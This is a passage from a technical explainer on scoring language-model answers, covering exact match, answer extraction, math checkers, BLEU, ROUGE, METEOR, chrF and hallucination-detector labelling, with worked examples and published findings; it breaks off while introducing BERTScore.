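Containment correctly accepts B because it ignores the words around the match, but this means it also accepts "He came back in 1994, not 1995" and "1994, 1995 or 1996". A model can therefore improve its chances of being marked correct by listing several guesses. Short references can also match by accident, as "no" does in "Norway", so the rule should compare whole words. Containment still needs short references, though, since none of the four responses contains the full sentence about Jordan.

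A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In `(March )?(18, )?1995`, the question marks make the bracketed parts optional, so the pattern matches "1995", "March 1995" and "March 18, 1995". B passes if the scorer searches for the pattern anywhere in the response, which has the same risks as containment, but fails if the pattern has to match the whole response.

### What exact match rejects

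The study by Kamalloo and colleagues gives the most detailed account of these errors, although its models are now several generations old. Its 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had given it or whether it was a stored reference, and they could use a search engine. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

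Human judgement changed the winner as well as the scores. Exact match ranked EMDR², a system that looks up passages in Wikipedia, first and InstructGPT with sample questions second from last. Human judges ranked that version of InstructGPT first, almost three points ahead of EMDR². The partial credit in F1 helped little. F1 still ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the bottom two places, and its Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.37, against 0.23 for exact match.

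Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. These were the main classes:

| Why the strings differed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has many answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the references |
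| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | Two dates for the next episode of *iZombie* |

A smaller class covers numbers, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". The human judges were fairly generous with these and even accepted "1524" and "the 16th century" as the same answer.

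Many of these mismatches are shallow. About a tenth of the 493 were longer explanations that included the reference word for word, which containment would have accepted. Another 11.4% differed from the reference by a word or two, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Regular expressions should help with such cases, and Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 older questions whose references are patterns. Pattern matching ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. It also ranked a hand-engineered system from 2002 above every modern one, whereas people rated both versions of InstructGPT higher.

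Exact match does much better when all the systems write in the same style. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues describe a contest for compact question-answering systems. Three people rated each answer from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. The share that was definitely correct exceeded the exact-match score by between 18% and 32% of that score. These are some of the results:

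| System | Exact match | Definitely correct |
|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44% | 39.40% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06% | 42.23% |

The first two systems swapped places, as did the last two. These were the only reversals among the 28 pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.86. All eight systems were designed to give short answers. For such systems, exact match seems good enough to detect a difference of several points, but not of one point.

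The human scores in this contest aren't exact either. The raters agreed on whether an answer was definitely correct in 85.7% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. When a question asked who has the most Super Bowl rings, they disagreed about whether a team was an acceptable answer. Counting possibly correct answers as correct would raise FB Hybrid's score from 67% to 80%.

### Finding the answer in a long response

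SQuAD systems returned only the answer, but a current model often writes several paragraphs of reasoning first, so the scorer has to find the final answer before comparing it. The prompt usually includes an instruction to end with a fixed phrase, such as "the answer is", or to put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame in the typesetting language LaTeX. A regular expression then extracts the text after the phrase or inside the box.

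The choice of extraction rule can matter more than the choice of model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. Verma then scored the same saved responses with three extraction rules.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
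| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, then fall back on the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. The second missed answers that didn't appear at the marker. The first gave the highest score, but Verma had no human labels for these responses, so the experiment can't show which rule was most accurate.

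Taking the last number can extract the wrong one, such as 1993 from "He came back in 1995, after retiring in 1993." It can also credit a response that never reaches a conclusion, if the last number in its working happens to equal the reference. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models with worked solutions, avoids the rule on the harder MATH benchmark for this reason, and warns that the rule would favour models that write shorter solutions.

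Sometimes there is no final answer to extract because the response was cut short. In another of Verma's experiments, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost every response finished and accuracy was 93.18%. The share of responses that hit the limit is easy to record and should accompany the score.

Small differences in formatting also cause problems. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, extracts answers from models' responses to MMLU-Pro questions. Most models used the required phrase in more than 95% of their responses, but two DeepSeek models used it in only 70–80%, mainly because they left out spaces. Number formats also differ between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available script for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops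 the zeros after it. German writes one thousand as "1.000", which the script would reduce to "1". A model could therefore score lower in German than in English just because the punctuation differs.

Researchers deal with unreadable responses in different ways. *ABCD* tries looser patterns and, if those fail, picks an option at random, which earns some credit by luck. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counts them as wrong. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a small language model to look for the final answer. That model can also make mistakes, so Bean and colleagues recommend validating it like any other part of the scorer.

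Checking an extractor by hand takes little time. *Brevity Constraints* reports a manual check of 200 random responses, in which 197 of the extractions (98.5%) were correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be about 4%. The sample also provides little evidence about any single model, which matters if most of the failures come from one.

### Knowledge and obedience to format

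The easiest way to make exact match usable is to ask the model for an answer in the same format as the reference. If the prompt about Jordan adds "Reply with the year only", the model that wrote response B will probably write "1995" and get full credit.

But the score then depends on two abilities. Let $c$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $f$ the share of those correct answers that appear in a form the scorer accepts. If the scorer accepts no wrong answers, then

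$$\text{score} = c \times f.$$

In the data from Kamalloo and colleagues, people judged 71.4% of answers correct for both InstructGPT, without sample questions in its prompt, and R2-D2, a system built for short answers, so the two have the same $c$. Their exact match scores were 12.6% and 52.8%, so $f$ is 0.18 for InstructGPT and 0.74 for R2-D2. Adding sample questions to the prompt raised InstructGPT's $f$ to 0.45.

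Smaller differences in how often models use the expected answer format can still reverse a ranking. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly and puts 85% of those answers in the expected format, its exact match score is 72%. A model that answers only 80% correctly but uses the expected format for 95% of those answers scores 76%.

Many current models follow simple format instructions almost perfectly. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), all 792 responses in the main experiment had the required format, and the checker could interpret the mathematics in 789 of them. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the script couldn't extract an option from 1.5% of 345,600 responses to multiple-choice questions in several languages, and the rate for the worst model was 4.2%. The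 DeepSeek results in *ABCD* show that some models don't follow format instructions as well, so each new model needs checking.

A format error should lower the score if another program has to read the output, but not if the test is meant to measure what a model knows. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks ask for structured output, such as JSON, for at least some of their tasks. They suggest testing format-following separately and letting models try again after a format error. At a minimum, a benchmark can report each model's share of unreadable responses next to its accuracy.

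### Checking mathematical answers

Mathematical answers need more than string comparison, because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number. The procedure in *Entropy Regularization* for the MATH benchmark is typical:

1. Take the contents of the last box in the response. If there is no box, accept an explicit "the final answer is".
2. Clean the answer and the reference by removing units and currency signs and writing fractions and roots in one standard way. Accept the answer if the strings now match.
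3. If both are plain numbers, accept the answer if they differ by no more than one millionth.
4. Otherwise, turn both into algebraic expressions, subtract one from the other and simplify. Accept the answer if the result is zero.

The fourth step treats $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ as the same answer. It has a five-second limit because some expressions would take far longer to process. Math-Verify, a popular checker from Hugging Face, works similarly. According to *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), it converts both answers into expressions for SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, and compares those.

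Some benchmarks use simpler checks. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) cleans the LaTeX code and then compares the answers as strings, comparing them numerically only when both are plain numbers. Its checker treats different ways of typing the fraction ½ as equal but rejects 0.5. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows a stricter script that rejects "f(x) = 2x", even though it matches the reference, because the model had put its answer in a box. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that were rejected because of a space or because the model wrote ∞ instead of +∞.

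Such checkers therefore reject many correct answers, but they rarely accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o provided the reference labels, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

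Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Stronger models solve problems that weaker ones can't, and the answers to those problems tend to be complicated expressions that are hard to match. A checker that worked well on older models may understate the progress of newer ones.

The checkers reject more correct answers outside mathematics. They handle units poorly, for example, and can reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct across many subjects. The acceptance rate was lowest for lists and phrases. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

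Checkers can also disagree with each other. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares four of them on rewritten answers that are provably equal to the reference. The least tolerant accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most tolerant 95.2%, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026). One checker also systematically accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative difference of one in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. That tolerance would be sensible for a measurement, but in a counting problem 10,001 is wrong.

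### When exact match is the right choice

Exact match takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why an answer failed. These advantages matter most when a correct answer has only one reasonable form. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, recommends exact match for classification labels, and for short facts if the cleaning rules are fixed in advance. Changing the rules after seeing a model's mistakes can favour that model. Raschka would compare JSON field by field, since the order of fields doesn't matter, and would run tests on program code.

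Exact match can work well for word puzzles. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models had to find a single Dutch word that fits three clues. The researchers reviewed 532 rejected answers that had each come up at least six times and found only three that should have been accepted. They didn't review most of the rarer answers, but the clues allow so few alternatives that a short list of reference answers is nearly complete.

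Exact match can be more accurate than a language model as a grader. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* first used a model to grade its multiple-choice questions, but switched to comparing option letters after a check against human verdicts showed that the model gave credit for too many wrong answers.

When answers vary more in form, exact match can still score some of them. Huang and colleagues first ran a rule-based checker and sent only the answers it rejected to a language model. The combination recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were right.

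## BLEU, ROUGE and other n-gram metrics

Exact match works poorly for translations and summaries because two good ones are rarely identical. N-gram metrics give partial credit by counting the runs of words or characters that a response shares with one or more references. Token F1 does this with single words, but longer runs also capture some word order. For example, "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have a perfect token F1 score when compared with each other, but they share no two-word runs.

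The best-known n-gram metrics are BLEU, METEOR and chrF, developed for translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarisation. Researchers later applied them to tasks with far more varied answers, such as conversation and long explanations, where the scores agree much less well with human judgements.

### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced the metric in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They wanted to give developers a quick substitute for human ratings when testing each change to a translation system.

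BLEU starts from precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A response that repeats "the" seven times would have a plain precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". To prevent this, BLEU clips each n-gram's count at the highest number of times it occurs in any one reference. The reference here has "the" twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

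For sentence $S$ in the test set, let $c_S(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the response and $m_S(g)$ the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. The clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_S \sum_g \min(c_S(g),\, m_S(g))}{\sum_S \sum_g c_S(g)}.$$

Standard BLEU calculates $p_1$ to $p_4$ and takes their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Long runs of words match much less often than single words, so single words would dominate an ordinary average.

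Precision alone would favour very short responses, since "the NBA" is easier to get right than a full sentence. Recall would normally prevent this, but it is hard to define with several references. A good translation should use one of the alternative wordings, not all of them. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

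Here $c$ is the total length of the responses and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length for each sentence.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through a machine translation of a news sentence about a man boarding a plane. The translation ends with the garbled phrase "which will to Miami, Florida". Counting punctuation, it has 18 tokens. The four reference translations contain 15 of these, along with 10 of its 17 two-token runs, 5 of its 16 three-token runs and 3 of its 15 four-token runs. The reference closest in length also has 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is about 0.42, which most papers would report as 42.

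The sums in the formula run over the whole test set because Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to score systems, not single sentences. A good sentence may share no four-token run with its references, which makes $p_4$, and therefore the whole product, 0. Across thousands of sentences, some four-token runs almost always match. Using several references also helps, because each one adds acceptable wordings.

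### What ROUGE, METEOR and chrF change

Lin (2004) built ROUGE for summaries, where the main concern is whether the response covers the right content. ROUGE-N was therefore originally defined as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the response. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. Recall was a reasonable choice for summarisation contests with a fixed word limit. Without a limit, a model can raise its recall by writing more, so most packages now also report precision and F1.

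ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Its F1 has the same formula as token F1, except that the length $L$ of this subsequence replaces the number of shared words. For a response of $m$ words and a reference of $n$,

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to correct several faults in BLEU, especially its lack of recall and its zeros for single sentences. METEOR pairs each word of the response with at most one word of the reference. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and finally synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. From the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of these pairs, it calculates

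$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P},$$

which depends mostly on recall. It then groups the paired words into as few unbroken chunks as possible and subtracts a penalty for scattered matches:

$$\text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right).$$

Banerjee and Lavie illustrate chunks by scoring "the president spoke to the audience" against the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words of the first sentence match in two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", for a score of 0.85.

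METEOR was tested on seven Chinese-to-English systems whose translations people had rated for accuracy and fluency. At system level, its correlation with the ratings was 0.96, against 0.82 for BLEU. Single-word recall alone reached 0.94, so most of the gain came from measuring recall. For single sentences from the same systems, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.33.

Popović (2015) proposed chrF, which compares runs of characters. It needs no rule for dividing text into words, and it gives partial credit when two forms of a word share most of their letters. The usual version averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters and combines them as

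$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

with $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs, according to the translation company Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*.

### The Jordan answers

The reference sentence "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." shows how all four metrics treat a factual error. Response C is identical except that it gives the year as 1994. If the full stop counts as a token, C's precisions for sequences of one to four tokens are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and its BLEU score is 0.75. The correct response B, "He came back in March 1995.", shares three tokens and one pair with the reference but no sequence of three or more tokens, so its BLEU score is 0.

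| Metric | C (wrong) | B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| METEOR, 2005 version | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| chrF | 0.94 | 0.14 |

METEOR's synonym matching doesn't help B because it compares single words, and "came back" is two words. Smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, helps only a little. A common method treats the first zero as a half and the second as a quarter, which raises B's BLEU score to 0.11.

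Adding a second reference that resembles B does not solve the problem. Suppose the benchmark also stores "He came back to the NBA in 1995." B now matches six of its seven tokens, three of its six pairs and one of its five three-token runs. It still has no four-token match, so its unsmoothed BLEU score remains 0. Smoothing raises the score to 0.24, which is still far below C's.

This is an unfair test of BLEU as a corpus metric. If B and C were the whole test set, BLEU would pool their counts into precisions of 11/16, 7/14, 5/12 and 4/10. With the brevity penalty, the score would be 0.43, and B's missing matches would no longer make the score zero. In a large translation test, small but serious errors and good wordings absent from the references have little effect on the ranking of systems if they occur about equally often in all of them.

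Pooling can't help when one model writes like C and another like B. The first could get the year wrong in every answer and still outscore the second, however many questions the benchmark contains. The result therefore depends on how similar the systems' styles are, which translation research has tested directly.

### Evidence from translation

Callison-Burch and colleagues first showed how little BLEU constrains word order. They cut the Miami translation wherever two neighbouring tokens didn't match a pair in the references, which left eight pieces. Rearranging the pieces can't reduce the number of matches, so all 40,320 possible orderings score at least as well as the original. One begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some sentences in a 2005 contest, there were more than $10^{73}$ such versions.

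The contest results are stronger evidence, because actual translation systems don't shuffle their output at random. Of the seven entries that translated Arabic into English, the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce it by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The squared correlation ($R^2$) between BLEU and human ratings of accuracy was 0.14 with this entry included and 0.87 without it. The other six entries all used the same kind of statistical translation and the same training texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

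A second experiment compared statistical systems with Systran, a commercial system that used hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of their data, which gave it a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three people then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. Exact match similarly gave InstructGPT scores that were too low, as its correct answers were in a different style from those of the older systems.

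Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing similar systems or successive versions of one system. They advised against using it to compare very different methods or to detect improvements that affect only a few sentences.

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute for a patient's health, such as the level of a virus in the blood. Under this standard, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high, 0.70 to 0.85 is medium, and anything lower is inadequate. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations, and also for other kinds of generated text, whether BLEU was used to score whole systems or single texts.

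Even for whole translation systems, the results varied widely. Ten papers on the annual WMT contests from 2007 to 2016 covered news translation between German and English. The correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English, and from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English to German. The contests changed their correlation formula in 2014, but all four values predate the change. A good result for BLEU in one contest was therefore weak evidence that it would work in the next.

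The human ratings in these studies were themselves a substitute for measuring usefulness. Only one paper in the review compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people completed a task using the text, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative. Reiter accepts BLEU as a way for developers to discard bad ideas quickly, but not as the main evidence in a published paper.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. The trade publication Slator reports that they identified researchers' reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics as a major problem. Newer metrics based on neural networks agree with human judgments better than BLEU does for most major languages.

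### Conversation

A remark in a conversation limits the reply much less than a German sentence limits its English translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have opposite meanings and no words in common, so the model's BLEU score is 0. Even a metric that compared their meanings perfectly would show that they disagree.

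Liu and colleagues had people rate replies from several systems, some of which chose an existing reply while others wrote a new one. The conversations came from Twitter and from a technical support forum for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Each reply had only one reference. These are the Spearman correlations with the human ratings of single replies:

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
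|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the human judges against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU-2 counts matching sequences of up to two words, while BLEU-4, the standard version, counts sequences of up to four. On the Ubuntu data, none of the metrics had a correlation with human ratings that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The human judges agreed closely with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the result.

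Part of the Twitter correlation seems to have come from punctuation and common words such as "the", which carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Length also affected scores. Replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, against 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the two groups almost equally.

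These results are for individual items, so the metrics could still be better at ranking whole systems. But Reiter's review found weak system-level correlations for most generated text other than translation, so there is little reason to expect that they are.

### Long answers

Acceptable answers can vary even more when they are a paragraph long. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They built a system that searches Wikipedia and then writes an answer. It ranked first on the public leaderboard with a ROUGE-L score of about 23. RAG, an earlier system that also looked up documents, scored 14.

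They then found that trivial methods could also beat RAG. Copying the question several times was enough, and so was giving a randomly chosen answer to another question. For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, they report these ROUGE-L scores:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| An unrelated answer about internet "fast lanes" | 19.4 |
| An answer written by a person | 18.6 |
| The system's answer, using the documents it had found | 19.0 |
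| The system's answer, using random documents | 24.8 |

The last answer scored highest even though it kept repeating how expensive shielding is. ROUGE-L rewards such text because any two long English passages share many small words, such as "the", "of", "to" and "a". Some of these are bound to occur in the same order, and ROUGE-L counts them however far apart they are. A longer answer gives them more chances to match.

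In about 200 comparisons, human readers preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yet the system's answers had a higher average ROUGE-L score than the human-written ones, so a developer who relied on the metric would have concluded that the system wrote better than people.

In one comparison, ROUGE-L did match readers' judgments. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random ones, its average score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and readers had only a slight preference between the two kinds of answer. Both kinds came from the same model with the same settings, the situation in which n-gram metrics are most reliable. The scores showed that searching Wikipedia made little difference, but they did not show that both kinds of answer were much worse than a person's.

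Researchers still report n-gram scores for long answers, usually with other measures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used BLEU and ROUGE for a benchmark with 737 free-text legal questions. But they based their conclusions about reliability on a separate measure of factual correctness, and they checked that measure's ranking of 15 models against a model judge and blind scoring by legal experts. Splitting a long answer into claims gives more direct evidence of which parts are correct than n-gram overlap does.

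### Summaries

ROUGE worked best when summarisation systems all learned from the same kind of reference. A typical system before 2022 trained on thousands of news articles with their published summaries and learned to write similar summaries. Its ROUGE score measured partly how well it covered the article and partly how well it had learned the publication's style.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) compared systems trained specially for summarisation with GPT-3, which received only an instruction to summarise. People who compared the summaries strongly preferred GPT-3's, although ROUGE scored them well below those of the specially trained systems. Part of the problem was that the reference summaries in the standard datasets differed from what readers wanted. A better metric that used the same references would therefore fix only some of the scoring errors.

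The experiment covered only English news. GPT-3's training might also have included human preferences between summaries, which could help explain why people liked its style, but the ROUGE ranking was still a poor guide to what they preferred.

Current language models are closer to GPT-3 in this respect than to the older systems, since most summarise from instructions. A low ROUGE score for such a model may mean that its summaries miss the main point, or only that they differ from the references in length, order or emphasis. Someone has to read a sample of the summaries to tell which.

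### Different programs, different scores

BLEU scores from different papers can be incomparable even when the test set is the same. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, which is larger than the improvements many papers claimed. The differences arose mainly because researchers tokenized the reference text differently.

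Response C shows how this happens. Its BLEU score is 0.75 if the full stop is a separate token. If the program splits the text only at spaces, "1994." becomes one token, the precisions become 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU rises to 0.84 for the same response and reference. The effect is much smaller over a whole test set with longer sentences, but the differences between competing systems are also much smaller there.

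Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes ordinary text and divides it into tokens itself. It also prints a short line recording its version and settings, which researchers can copy into their papers. SacreBLEU also calculates chrF.

ROUGE has more settings, and people agree less about how to set them. A program may reduce words to their stems, remove common words, truncate long summaries, or report recall instead of F1. Suppose a model answers "Michael Jordan returns to the NBA in 1995." Without stemming, "returns" doesn't match "returned", and the ROUGE-L score is 0.88, the same as for response C, which has the wrong year. Stemming raises the score to 1.

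ROUGE-L has two versions for texts of several sentences. One treats the whole text as a single sequence of words, while the other compares sentence by sentence and combines the matches. Google's `rouge-score` package calls them `rougeL` and `rougeLsum`. The input to `rougeLsum` should have each sentence on its own line, so removing the line breaks can change the score.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Grusky estimates that thousands of papers used unofficial packages with programming errors that produced incorrect scores. Few papers named their software, so readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong.

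Anyone comparing a new model with an old one should obtain the old model's responses and score both sets with the same program. If those responses aren't available, a small difference from a published BLEU or ROUGE score means very little. A paper should report the package, its version, every non-default setting, and the number and origin of the references.

### When ROUGE decides which answers are true

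Researchers have also used ROUGE to test *hallucination detectors*. A detector is meant to predict which responses are false, often from signs of uncertainty such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words. To test one, researchers need to label each response as correct or wrong. Many have avoided paying for human labels by counting a response as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds a cut-off such as 0.3.

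This rule punishes length. Suppose the reference is a single word and a response of $m$ words contains it. The longest common subsequence has length 1, so

$$F = \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

A correct response of five words scores 0.33, and one of six words scores 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, every correct response of six words or more counts as a hallucination, including response B, which has six. The results are worse with the sentence reference, because B still scores 0.29 while C, which has the wrong year, scores 0.88 and counts as correct.

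The usual measure for a detector is *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A simple detector could count words and treat longer responses as more suspicious. The reference is "1995", and the question refers to Jordan's first return, so D is wrong.

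| Response | Words | Label from ROUGE-L | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1995" | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| B: "He came back in March 1995." | 6 | Wrong | Correct |
| C: "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1994." | 8 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D: "2001" | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

Counting words has an AUROC of 0.83 with the ROUGE-L labels, which would make it look like a useful detector. Its AUROC falls to 0.63 with the human labels, which differ only in B's label.

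Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in published detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, they compared ROUGE labels with human judgments and found that the labels had high recall but very low precision. When they retested established detectors using a language model's labels, which matched human judgments better, the measured performance of some fell by as much as 45.9%. Simple rules based on response length could rival far more complex detectors.

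The errors can also change which method appears best. Some uncertainty methods add a penalty for each word the model gave a low probability, so longer responses tend to look more uncertain. ROUGE-L also tends to mark longer responses wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski et al., 2025) proves that when a method and its labels share a bias, AUROC rankings shift systematically. Adding more test questions won't remove the effect, because the errors don't average out.

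They confirmed this with seven labelling methods, four datasets and four models. Labels from language models were the least affected by length. These labels also contain errors, so a detector's reported AUROC deserves more trust if its ranking holds up on a sample with human labels. When the only labels come from ROUGE, it helps to check first how well response length alone would have done.

### Where n-gram metrics still help

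N-gram metrics measure how similar two strings are, so they are useful for regression tests, which check whether a change to software has accidentally altered its behaviour. A developer can save a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, update the software, run the prompts again and calculate chrF between the old and new responses. If the score drops suddenly for one group of prompts, the developer can read those responses. The test takes little enough compute to run every day, and it always gives the same score for the same text. It doesn't measure whether the new responses are better, and it works best with settings that make the model's output repeatable.

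N-gram overlap can also help detect copying. A long run of words that occurs in both a response and a source is rarely a coincidence, although it may be a quotation or a stock phrase. Shorter overlaps need to be compared with a baseline. Krishna and colleagues measured the share of nouns and numbers in their system's answers that appeared in the Wikipedia passages it had found but not in the question. The share was 34.4% when the system saw those passages while writing and 31.7% when it didn't, so most of the overlap came from the shared topic rather than from use of the passages.

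Word overlap detects copied wording but misses ideas restated in different words. The ELI5 paper compared the words in questions to try to keep similar ones from appearing in both the training and test data. Krishna and colleagues later had people check the validation questions, which researchers use to test a system during development, and found that at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set.

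Character metrics also remain useful for languages that neural models cover badly. A neural metric needs training text in the language, and ideally human ratings too, while chrF needs only a reference. It also handles languages that change word endings better than BLEU does. In Finnish, "talossa" means "in the house" and "talosta" means "from the house". BLEU counts them as different words, while chrF gives partial credit for the shared letters. That credit is too high if the difference between "in" and "from" matters, so chrF is better for comparing systems over many sentences than for checking a single sentence.

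A simple metric can also detect errors that a neural one misses. Kanojia and colleagues' quality estimates rated fluent Russian above correct Armenian, but the two languages use different alphabets, so Russian text would score close to zero on chrF against an Armenian reference. Running chrF alongside a neural metric takes little extra compute, and responses on which the two scores differ sharply are good ones to show to a native speaker.

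## Metrics built on embeddings and human ratings

N-gram metrics give response B little credit because "came back" and "returned" share no words. A neural network trained on large amounts of text represents the two phrases by similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, because they occur in similar sentences. BERTScore compares embeddings directly, while BLEURT, COMET and MetricX use them to predict the score a person would give. Most of the evidence about these metrics comes from translation, where an annual contest compares them with human ratings. Their rankings have changed sharply from year to year.

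### BERTScore by hand

BERTScore, which dates from 2020, has four steps:

1. A pretrained network, such as BERT or its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, splits the response and the reference into tokens and gives each token a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "back" has one vector in "came back" and another in "back pain".
2. For every pair of a response token $x$ and a reference token $y$, the program computes the cosine similarity $\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
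3. Each token takes its highest similarity to any token in the other text. This matching is *greedy*: every token chooses independently, so several can choose the same partner.
4. The average over the $m$ response tokens is precision, and the average over the $n$ reference tokens is recall:

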